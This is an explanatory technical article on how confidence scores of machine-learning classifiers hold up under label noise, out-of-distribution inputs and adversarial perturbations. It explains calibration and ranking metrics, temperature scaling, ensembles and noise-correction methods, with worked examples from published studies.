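# Robustness of confidence scores to label noise, out-of-distribution data and adversarial attacks, and how to measure it

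## What confidence scores are and what disturbs them

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Most research on such scores concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a news story, to one of a fixed list of classes. If a classifier labels a hundred photographs "cat" and gives each label a score of 0.8, about eighty of them should show cats. A score is robust if it keeps that meaning when people supply wrong labels, when inputs stop resembling the training data, or when someone deliberately tampers with an input.

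Confidence scores matter because other parts of a system act on them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, argue that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and that a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor in the same situation. Systems usually act on the score through a threshold. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe a selective predictor as a model plus a rule that gives the model's answer if the score exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. The classifier in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) works this way, keeping its most confident predictions and deferring the rest. Engineers choose the threshold on held-out data. If the relationship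 between score and accuracy later changes, the same threshold lets more errors through or sends experts too many easy cases.

### From raw outputs to a score

A neural network classifier ends in a row of raw outputs, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one, and the commonest confidence score is simply the largest of them:

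$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}},\qquad \text{confidence}=\max_k \pi_k .$$

Suppose a classifier produces logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox when given a photograph. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and their sum is 11.21. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence score of 0.66.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as the baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs, and they acknowledged its defects. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest change in a logit can change the score a lot (raising the cat logit from 2.0 to 3.0 increases the score to 0.84). The probabilities also have to add up to one over the known classes, even when the picture shows none of them.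 When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, the network's average score was 91%.

Confidence scores can also be obtained in other ways. One is to train several networks and use the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty. In *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) found the training examples nearest to a new input in the network's internal representation and computed the share labelled with the predicted class, giving closer examples more weight. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a selector that picks an earlier snapshot of the network for each input to supply the confidence score. A language model can also include its confidence in its reply, as a percentage or a phrase like "fairly sure", which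 is called verbal confidence.

### Matching accuracy and ranking answers

People ask two things of a confidence score, and Geifman and colleagues recommend treating them as separate tasks. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Formally, a model has perfect calibration if, for every value $p$, the answers with score $p$ are right with probability $p$:

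$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p)=p .$$

The second task is ranking, which means giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that is right on 80% of cases and gives every case a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help decide which cases a doctor should see. If a model gave all its right answers 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.98, it would rank them perfectly, but its probabilities would be badly wrong. Real networks of the mid-2010s tended to fail in the second way. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of one wide residual network (a common image architecture) differed from its accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network of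 the same family on the same dataset, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 87% of the time.

According to Lane's *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that a model's structure affects calibration more than its size does. The review also reports that the newer models in that study, especially those without convolutions (layers that scan an image with small filters), were among the best calibrated. It is therefore no longer safe to generalise from the 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks had become overconfident as they grew deeper and wider.

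The definition above concerns only the top class. Lane also describes stricter definitions, which require the probability of every class, or the whole list of probabilities at once, to be right. These matter when an unlikely outcome would be very serious, such as when a model assigns 95% to "benign" and 5% to cancer. Most of the literature measures the top class.

### Four measures

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

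$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Binning helps because a finite test set has too few predictions at any exact score, such as 0.8137, to measure their accuracy. Lane also lists metrics that work without bins. Some fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence, and others sort the predictions by score and track cumulative accuracy.

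The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of case $i$ and 0 for the others:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\pi_{ik}-y_{ik})^2 .$$

The Brier score for the photograph above is 0.06 if the animal is a cat and 0.44 if it is a fox. Lane notes that the original definition leaves out the division by $K$ and runs from 0 to 2, so figures from two papers are comparable only if they use the same convention. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, is also a proper scoring rule. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You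 Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that ECE is not, since a model can reach a perfect ECE by predicting the base rates for every input.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Bigr),$$

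where $s$ is the score and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ count the right and wrong answers. A score with no information gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1. Researchers use the same formula with familiar inputs in place of right answers and unfamiliar inputs in place of wrong ones.

The risk-coverage curve stays closest to the use of a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those. To draw the curve, one rejects the least confident predictions step by step and records the error rate of what remains. The area under it (AURC) is an average over all the steps, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes as

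$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{(i)},$$

with $R_{(i)}$ the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. Lower is better. Take five answers in descending order of confidence: right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The successive error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is about 0.20. Had both errors come last, it would have been 0.13. For a network on CIFAR-100, Geifman and colleagues found an error rate of about 0.29 when the network answered everything and about 0.06 when it answered only the more confident half. Even a perfect ranking would have left that network with an AURC of 0.048, because its errors have to enter somewhere as coverage approaches 100%. They therefore subtract this floor and call the remainder the excess AURC. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) puts it, the plain AURC depends both on the model's base error rate and on how well the score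 ranks.

Suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence score of 0.9, and 90 are right. After a disturbance, it makes another 100 predictions, each with the same score, but only 70 are right.

| Measure | Before (90 right) | After (70 right) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AURC (ties in random order, on average) | 0.10 | 0.30 |

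The scores stayed the same while accuracy fell, so the gap between the two grew from 0 to 0.2. AUROC does not change, because the scores are all equal and cannot rank the answers. The Brier score rises by 0.16, which combines two effects. Lane gives the standard decomposition of a proper score into reliability (the squared calibration gap), minus resolution (how far accuracy varies between different scores), plus uncertainty (the unpredictability of the outcome itself). If the outcome is "this answer is right", resolution is zero here and uncertainty rises from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only 0.04 of the increase, and the other 0.12 comes from the model being wrong more often.

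Conversely, ECE can get worse while AUROC stays the same. Suppose 50 predictions have a score of 0.9 and 45 of them are right, while another 50 have a score of 0.6 and 30 of them are right. ECE is 0 and AUROC is 0.70. Squaring every score changes 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.6 to 0.36, which raises ECE to 0.165. AUROC is still 0.70 because squaring positive numbers preserves their order, as does any other strictly increasing rescaling. A study that reports only one of the two measures can therefore miss a failure that the other would show.

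### Temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular, is one of two remedies that appear in almost every comparison. It divides all the logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax. With $T=2$, the logits of the photograph become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the score drops from 0.66 to 0.50. A $T$ below 1 raises the top score instead. One finds $T$ by minimising log loss on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. The network itself does not change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

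Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ does not change which one is largest, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling with this property. With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by score. For example, an input with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 has a lower score than one with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. With $T=2$, which is equivalent to taking square roots of the probabilities and renormalising, the scores become 0.52 and 0.47, so the first input now ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore shift AUROC and AURC a little, although people often describe it as a pure calibration fix. The Pap smear paper gives a related warning that the AURC of pooled predictions from five models, each with its own temperature, can differ appreciably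 from the average of the five models' AURCs.

Mattei and Loureiro also show that, at the best $T$, the log loss expected under the rescaled probabilities equals the log loss measured on the calibration labels. The method therefore assumes that those labels are correct, and it carries over to new inputs only if they resemble the calibration set. A small calibration set can also produce a bad $T$. If the model makes no mistakes on it, the optimum is $T=0$, which pushes every score to 1. Mattei and Loureiro mention several safeguards, including forbidding values of $T$ below 1.

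Deep ensembles change how the model is trained. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, on the same data, each from a different random starting point and with the examples in a different order, and average their predicted probabilities. For example, if three networks classify pictures as cat, dog or fox, all three may give "cat" about 0.9 on a familiar picture, so the average is also about 0.9. On a strange picture, one network may give 0.9 to cat, another 0.9 to dog and the third 0.9 to fox, with 0.05 for each remaining class. Each network is overconfident, but the average is 0.33 for every class, the lowest confidence possible with three classes. Averaging only helps where the networks disagree. If they all make the same confident mistake, the average repeats it.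 With five networks, training and each prediction take five times as much computation.

### Where the disturbances enter

Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the data, can enter at three stages. In the training data it trains the network toward wrong answers, in the calibration data it distorts the adjustment of the network's scores, and in the test data it distorts the measurement of calibration. Suppose a two-class model gives scores of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, but annotators mislabel 10% of the cases at random. The recorded labels then agree with the model in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If those labels form the calibration set, temperature scaling lowers a correct score of 0.9 to 0.82. If they form the test set, the evaluator reports an ECE of 0.08 for a model whose true ECE is zero. Log loss is especially sensitive to label noise, as Lane remarks, because the loss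 for a confident wrong answer has no upper limit. One correct answer with a score of 0.999 and a wrong recorded label adds 6.9 to the total loss, about as much as 6,900 correct answers with the same score and correct labels.

The second disturbance is a change in the inputs, or out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A shifted input comes from a changed distribution but still belongs to one of the model's classes, like a rotated handwritten 7. A novel-class input belongs to none of them, like a letter of the alphabet given to a network trained only on digits. The rotated 7 has a right answer, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score still apply. Every answer the network can give for the letter is wrong, so one can only check whether the score is low, or at least lower than for real digits. These two checks can disagree. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment,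 the average score on noise was high, at 91%, but the AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 90%, because the scores on real digits were mostly even higher.

The third disturbance is deliberate. An attacker makes a small change to an input within a perturbation budget, the largest change the rules of the test allow, such as a few steps of brightness per pixel. One standard recipe is the fast gradient sign method. It computes in which direction each pixel would have to move to increase the model's loss, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ that way:

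$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y)\bigr).$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add such images to the training data to smooth the network's predictions. They suggest an $\epsilon$ of 1% of the input range, or 2.55 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that a person would hardly notice.

Most work on adversarial examples concerns label attacks, which make the model give a wrong answer. A confidence attack changes the score but not the answer. For example, an attacker might alter the photograph slightly so that its logits go from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to 1.4, 1.3 and 0.1. The answer is still "cat", but the score falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 now sends the case to a person instead of handling it automatically. An attacker who does this to thousands of inputs gives the reviewers more cases than they can handle. The attacker can also raise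 the score of an answer that was already wrong, so that nobody reviews it. Neither attack changes accuracy, so a test that only counts right answers will not detect them.

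## Experiments with wrong training labels

Label noise is the easiest of the three disturbances to study under controlled conditions. An experimenter replaces a known share of a dataset's trusted training labels with wrong ones, trains a classifier on the result and tests it on data with unaltered labels. Some networks trained this way are underconfident, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found in networks trained on clean labels, while others become extremely overconfident. The difference depends largely on whether the network has learned how often the labels are wrong or has memorised the individual wrong labels.

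### Learning the noise and memorising it

Suppose there are $k$ classes and the experimenter replaces a share $e$ of the labels with one of the other $k-1$ classes, each equally likely. Researchers call this symmetric noise. If an input belongs to a class with true probability $p$, its recorded label can name that class for two reasons. Either the true label was that class and survived, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or the true label was another class and the replacement happened to land on this one, which has probability $(1-p)e/(k-1)$. The recorded label therefore names the class with probability

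$$\tilde p=(1-e)\,p+\frac{e}{k-1}\,(1-p).$$

With ten classes and 20% label noise, a class with a true probability of 0.9 has a probability of only 0.722 under the noisy labels. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a network that minimises it on plenty of noisy data, without memorising individual labels, assigns that class 0.722 instead of 0.9.

Subtracting $1/k$ from both sides makes the pattern clearer:

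$$\tilde p-\frac1k=\Bigl(1-\frac{ek}{k-1}\Bigr)\Bigl(p-\frac1k\Bigr).$$

Every probability moves the same fraction (22% in the example) of the way toward $1/k$, the value of a pure guess. The order of the classes stays the same as long as $e$ is below $(k-1)/k$, which is 90% for ten classes, so the network gives the same answers with lower scores. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) prove that the order also stays the same if the noise rate varies from input to input, provided the wrong labels still spread evenly over the other classes. They also prove that the resulting probabilities are not calibrated against clean labels. On their two-class toy problem, flipping 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy on clean test data only from 0.992 to 0.984, but the network became visibly less certain.

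If the noise rate is the same everywhere, the ranking of inputs by score also stays the same, at least in this idealised case, and a simple rescaling could correct the scores. If the rate varies, the ranking can change, so AUROC can get worse as well as calibration. For example, an input with a true probability of 0.9 in a region with 30% noise gets a score of 0.63, which is lower than the score of an input with a true probability of 0.8 in a region without noise.

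Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, observed the underconfidence in practice. Their network was overconfident when trained on clean CIFAR-100 data and underconfident when each training label had a 30% chance of being corrupted. Cutting the clean data from 500 images per class to 50 made the network more overconfident, because accuracy dropped but confidence did not. When they corrupted some classes more than others, the network tended to be underconfident on the noisier classes and overconfident on the cleaner ones. A single temperature can't correct both, so they fitted a separate temperature for each predicted class, which improved both the average and the worst-class calibration error on the CIFAR datasets.

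Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence mainly to when training stops. They kept the network from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the best validation accuracy, which was epoch 61 with noisy labels and epoch 172 with clean ones. At epoch 61, the network had not yet fitted all its training labels. Once a large network fits them all, it can reduce the loss further only by scaling up its logits, which pushes its confidence toward 1 on new inputs too.

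Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* that if a network memorises every label, all its scores become 1 and its ECE equals one minus its accuracy. With 20% symmetric noise and classes that do not overlap, so that the true probability is always 0 or 1, a network that has memorised the labels has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8, while one that has learned only the noise frequencies has a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 1. Both have an ECE of 0.20, although the first is overconfident and the second underconfident. Their theorem makes the strong simplifying assumption that the training set contains every possible input exactly once. A real network also has to classify inputs it has never seen, so the result describes an extreme and doesn't predict the ECE of any particular network.

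### Label smoothing and corrected losses

Label smoothing is a common training technique that softens the usual targets of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With smoothing of strength $s$, each of the $k$ classes gets $s/k$ and the labelled class gets an extra $1-s$. For ten classes and $s=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. Label smoothing doesn't require an estimate of the noise rate.

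On average, smoothing turns a probability $p$ into $(1-s)p+s/k$, shrinking it toward $1/k$ just as symmetric noise does. With ten classes, 20% noise has the same average effect as smoothing with $s=0.22$. If a network has learned the noise frequencies, smoothing makes it even more underconfident. For example, noise reduces a true probability of 0.9 to 0.722, and smoothing with $s=0.1$ reduces it further to 0.66. Smoothing is more useful against memorisation. With these settings, the loss on a single example is lowest at a score of 0.91, so a network that fits a wrong label exactly gives it that score instead of one close to 1. Whether smoothing improves calibration on noisy data therefore depends on how far the network would have memorised its labels without it.

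The value of $s$ can also be negative. With 20% noise and ten classes, $s=-0.29$ gives the recorded class a target of 1.26 and every other class a target of −0.03, and on average these targets equal the clean probabilities. Under symmetric noise, this is equivalent to backward correction, which weights the loss by the inverse of the noise process and requires the noise rate. Feng and colleagues leave backward correction out of their main analysis because the negative weights let the loss fall without limit, which makes training prone to collapse.

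Feng and colleagues concentrate on forward correction, which applies the noise formula to the network's output during training. If the network gives 0.9 to a class, the method converts this to 0.722 before comparing it with the noisy label. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the network's own output equals the clean probability, so its ECE would be zero. Researchers had usually blamed the method's disappointing results on poor estimates of the noise matrix, the table of probabilities that each true class is recorded as each class. Feng and colleagues therefore supplied the true matrix. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100, test accuracy was higher than without correction early in training, but later fell to the same poor level.

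Memorisation also explains this. For a single recorded label, the corrected loss is lowest when the network gives all its probability to the class most likely to have produced that label. Under symmetric noise, that is the recorded class, so forward correction ends with the same wrong answer and the same score of 1 as ordinary training. Knowing the exact noise rate does not help once the network has fitted the labels individually. The claim about confidence comes from the theorem, not from the plotted experiment, which concerns accuracy.

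### Noise-robust losses

Another family of methods replaces log loss with a loss whose minimum stays put when someone adds noise. A loss $\ell(q,y)$, where $q$ is the network's list of probabilities and $y$ the label, is symmetric if its values over all $k$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$ for every $q$. Mean absolute error, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and the 0-or-1 targets, has this property. Under symmetric noise, the expected loss for an example with true label $y$ is

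$$(1-e)\,\ell(q,y)+\frac{e}{k-1}\bigl(C-\ell(q,y)\bigr)=\Bigl(1-\frac{ek}{k-1}\Bigr)\ell(q,y)+\frac{eC}{k-1}.$$

This is a positive multiple of the clean loss plus a constant, so the same network minimises both. The user has to know that the noise rate is below $(k-1)/k$ but does not have to estimate it.

Olmin and Lindsten accept that such losses protect accuracy but argue that they fail to give reliable probabilities. In a two-class problem where class 1 has a true probability of 0.7 and the network gives it probability $q$, the expected mean absolute error is $2\times0.7(1-q)+2\times0.3q=1.4-0.8q$. This error falls as $q$ rises, so it is lowest at $q=1$. The network's confidence is then 100% on inputs where it is right 70% of the time, even with clean labels and unlimited data.

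No loss can be both strictly proper and robust to label noise. A strictly proper loss has its only minimum at the true probabilities of the labels the network trains on, so the minimum moves when noise changes those probabilities. A robust loss is defined as one whose minimum stays in place. Symmetric losses still give correct scores if the classes never overlap, because 100% confidence is then justified. When the noise rate varies between inputs, even the accuracy guarantee requires that the loss on clean data can reach zero, which for mean absolute error also means that the classes can't overlap.

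They also tested whether mean absolute error prevents memorisation by training small networks on handwritten digits with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. With log loss, accuracy on the noisy training labels approached 100% within 500 epochs and accuracy on clean test data fell. With mean absolute error, test accuracy stayed high when training started from random weights. When it started from the weights that log loss had produced, the networks overfitted and reached a lower training loss. This suggests that the networks started from random weights seemed robust because they got stuck before reaching the minimum that the theory describes. Anyone who uses this loss is therefore relying partly on training happening to get stuck, and an evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss the distorted scores.

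### Calibrating on wrong labels

One can also correct the calibration step without changing the trained network. Wrong labels at this step make the chosen temperature too high. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis on medical images, Penso (2025) found that the temperature rose linearly with the noise level.

His remedy inverts the noise formula within bins. He sorts the calibration examples by confidence, cuts them into bins of equal size, and computes the share $\tilde A_i$ of predictions in bin $i$ that match the recorded labels. With symmetric noise at a known rate $e$, the estimate of the clean accuracy is

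$$\hat A_i=\frac{\tilde A_i-\dfrac{e}{k-1}}{1-e-\dfrac{e}{k-1}} .$$

For ten classes and 20% noise, an observed agreement of 0.722 corresponds to a corrected accuracy of 0.9. Penso clips the corrected accuracies to lie between 0 and 1, then averages the gaps between them and the mean confidence of each bin to get Noisy-adaECE ("ada" for the adaptive, equal-sized bins). He picks the temperature that minimizes this average. He doesn't need to know which labels are wrong, because only the average number of errors in each bin matters. The bins must therefore be large enough for averages to be stable, and in his tests the results varied less as the calibration set grew.

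The table gives the calibration error of ResNet-50 networks after calibration with 20% wrong labels. The error is measured on clean test labels with equal-sized bins. In this experiment, Penso trained the networks on clean labels and supplied the correct noise rate.

| Images | Uncalibrated | Temperature from clean labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Noisy-adaECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% |
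| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 2.2% | 13.0% | 2.4% |

Ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no calibration in every row. Wrong labels harm calibration much more than training. When Penso put 20% noise into both the training and the calibration labels of the colon images, accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 84.5%, but ordinary temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 3.4% to 12.3%.

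The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the assumed noise rate. Suppose the true rate is again 20% among ten classes and the observed agreement is 0.722. Assuming 10% gives a corrected accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.90, which leads to an underconfident model. Assuming 30% gives 1.03, which is clipped to 1 and leads to an overconfident model. The same arithmetic applies to forward correction in its ideal case. Penso varied the assumed rate on the colon images, with a true rate of 20%, and found that a wide range of values still gave much better calibration than ordinary temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling is a weak baseline here, because ignoring the noise amounts to assuming a rate of zero.

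For asymmetric noise, Penso builds a table for each bin that counts how often each predicted class occurs with each recorded class, multiplies it by the inverse of the noise matrix, and adds up the diagonal to get the clean accuracy. This worked well with the true matrix. With a matrix estimated during training, it worked poorly on the full set of chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images have no finding. At 5% noise, the calibration error was 12.8% with the estimated matrix, 5.9% with ordinary temperature scaling and 4.3% with the true matrix. At 20% noise, the estimated matrix did better than ordinary scaling, with an error of 7.3% against 12.0%. Penso attributes the poor results to the unbalanced classes and knows of no reliable way to estimate the matrix for such data. On a balanced version of the dataset, the estimated matrix beat ordinary scaling at every noise level tested. Penso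 also adapts conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of one score, to noisy labels.

Both versions assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous images, where the network is also less sure. Suppose the network is 95% accurate on a bin of easy images, and only 5% of their labels are wrong. Correcting for an average label error rate of 20% gives an accuracy estimate above 1, which is clipped to 1. The method would therefore leave the network overconfident on these images, whose answers nobody reviews.

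Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, make a similar assumption, but they let every annotator have separate error rates. Their method covers models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If an annotator says "yes" to a share $a$ of the true negatives and a share $b$ of the true positives, they replace each recorded label $A$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) with

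$$U=\frac{A-a}{b-a}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.8$, a "yes" counts as 1.29 and a "no" as −0.14. These values make no sense for a single case, but their average over a bin is right. If 60% of the cases in a bin are truly positive, the annotator says yes to 52% of them, and $(0.52-0.1)/0.7$ recovers 0.6. Collecting more cases or taking a majority vote does not in general remove the bias that this correction removes.

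The error rates are usually unknown, but Hanada and Futami show that two annotators can be enough to estimate them. They split the cases into two groups, one with low model scores and one with high scores. In each group they record how often each annotator says yes and how often both do. This gives six equations for six unknowns (two error rates per annotator and the share of truly positive cases in each group). The solution is unique if the groups differ in their share of positives, both annotators are better than chance, and their mistakes are independent given the true label. The last condition fails if, for example, two doctors find the same images confusing.

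They also bound the error caused by misestimating the rates. For one annotator, the extra error in the estimated ECE is at most the larger of the errors in $a$ and $b$, divided by the estimated gap $b-a$. If the gap is 0.7 and the rates are off by 0.05, this alone can put the estimate off by about 0.07, which is more than the whole ECE of many calibrated networks. For a careless annotator with a gap of 0.2, the same error in the rates can put it off by 0.25. On partly synthetic benchmarks with clean labels available, their corrected ECE closely followed the ECE computed from those labels.

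### Labels written by a language model

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how wrong labels affect a classifier trained on labels written by a language model. The classifier, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and returns a probability for each option. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri kept an example only if a second pass, which saw just the message and the options, produced the intended answer. They then corrupted some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged.

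Besides symmetric noise, the experiments included a harder kind, in which each wrong label is the option that models trained on correct labels most often confuse with the right one.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (4 runs) | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric noise | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric noise | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
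| 40% symmetric noise | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% confusable options | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% label noise, the model went from overconfident to underconfident, but accuracy and ECE barely changed. ECE doesn't show this shift because it takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so a bin that is 7 points too confident counts the same as one that is 7 points too cautious. As the noise increases, the average gap shrinks from +6.6 points to zero, then becomes negative and grows, and the 10% run happened to land about as far below zero as the clean model was above it. With a fixed confidence threshold, the clean model would let through too many errors and the noisy one would refer too many cases.

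At 10% noise, the ECE (6.4) is also larger than the size of the average gap (4.6), which can only happen if some bins were still overconfident while most were underconfident. At 40%, the two numbers are almost equal, so practically every bin was underconfident. Reporting the signed gap next to ECE would take no extra work and would have shown the change immediately.

The drop in confidence roughly matches the noise formula. The clean models' mean confidence was 93.5%. From that starting point, for questions with three to twelve options, the formula gives about 84%, 75% and 57% at the three levels of symmetric noise. The measured values were 82.1%, 71.2% and 53.8%. Laya trained for only four epochs, so it plausibly learned the noise frequencies and had little time to memorise individual labels. Longer training harmed calibration on small clean subsets. With 143 examples, training for 54 epochs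 instead of 4 raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could have been chance. Khan and Misri didn't repeat the longer training with noisy labels, so it is unknown whether the sign would have changed back.

The cause of the underconfidence is also uncertain. Laya's training program sets aside a tenth of the examples to fit its temperatures, and in the noisy runs that tenth came from the corrupted file. Penso's results suggest that this alone would raise the temperature and lower the scores. Khan and Misri say that no run separates this effect from that of the wrong training labels. Each noisy row of the table comes from a single run. The change of sign appears in all four noisy runs, which makes it hard to dismiss, but the exact sizes could change with another random seed.

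Noise toward confusable options lowered accuracy by 7.4 points at the 20% level, compared with 3.4 for symmetric noise. The proof that noise preserves the order of the classes doesn't cover this case. Suppose option A has a true probability of 0.55 and option B has 0.45, and noise turns 20% of the A labels into B and 20% of the B labels into C. The recorded label is then A with probability 0.44 and B with probability 0.47, so a network that learns these probabilities perfectly gives the wrong answer. Ambiguous inputs are affected most. Khan and Misri used the test examples to work out which options were confusable, which may have made this noise look somewhat more harmful than it is. Every test example came from the same generator as the training data, so the experiment can't show how the scores would behave on real messages.

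### Noisy labels and unfamiliar inputs

Wrong training labels also affect how well a classifier detects inputs that belong to none of its classes. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 methods that use an existing classifier to score how unfamiliar an input is. Some use the softmax probabilities or the logits, and others measure how far the input's internal features lie from those of the training data. They applied each method to 396 classifiers, one for each combination of three architectures, 22 sets of training labels, three random seeds and two stopping points (the best epoch on clean validation data and the end of training).

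Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise. The first consisted of real mistakes, made by crowd workers labelling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or taken from shopping websites for a set of clothing photographs. Between 9% and 40% of the labels in these sets were wrong. For each set, they made two artificial versions with the same overall error rate. One reproduced how often each class was mislabelled as each other class, and the other spread the errors uniformly. They then measured how well the methods separated familiar test images from seven collections of unfamiliar ones, including textures, satellite images and food.

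With only 9% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the median AUROC across all methods and models fell by more than 5%. For the largest softmax probability, the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, the best network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels reached an AUROC of 91.3%. The best reached 85.2% with 9% human errors and 82.4% with 9% uniform errors. On the 100-class version of CIFAR-100, the best AUROC for this score fell from 79.9% to 70.9% with 40% human errors and to 66.9% with uniform ones. These best results overstate typical performance, since each comes from the best combination of architecture, seed and stopping point for that set of labels.

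Much of the loss comes from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. AUROC averages over pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, so one can split it exactly, with $\alpha$ as the classifier's accuracy on familiar images:

$$\text{AUROC}=\alpha\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}} .$$

The first term compares correctly classified familiar images with unfamiliar ones, and the second does the same for misclassified familiar images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that for the largest softmax probability the median of the second AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level, however accurate the classifier was. If the first AUROC is 0.95 and the second is 0.5, the total is 0.93 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.84 for one with 75% accuracy. The second total is lower only because the detector has more misclassified images to confuse with unfamiliar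 ones. A benchmark that uses an easy, cleanly labelled dataset hides this weakness because the classifier makes hardly any mistakes on it.

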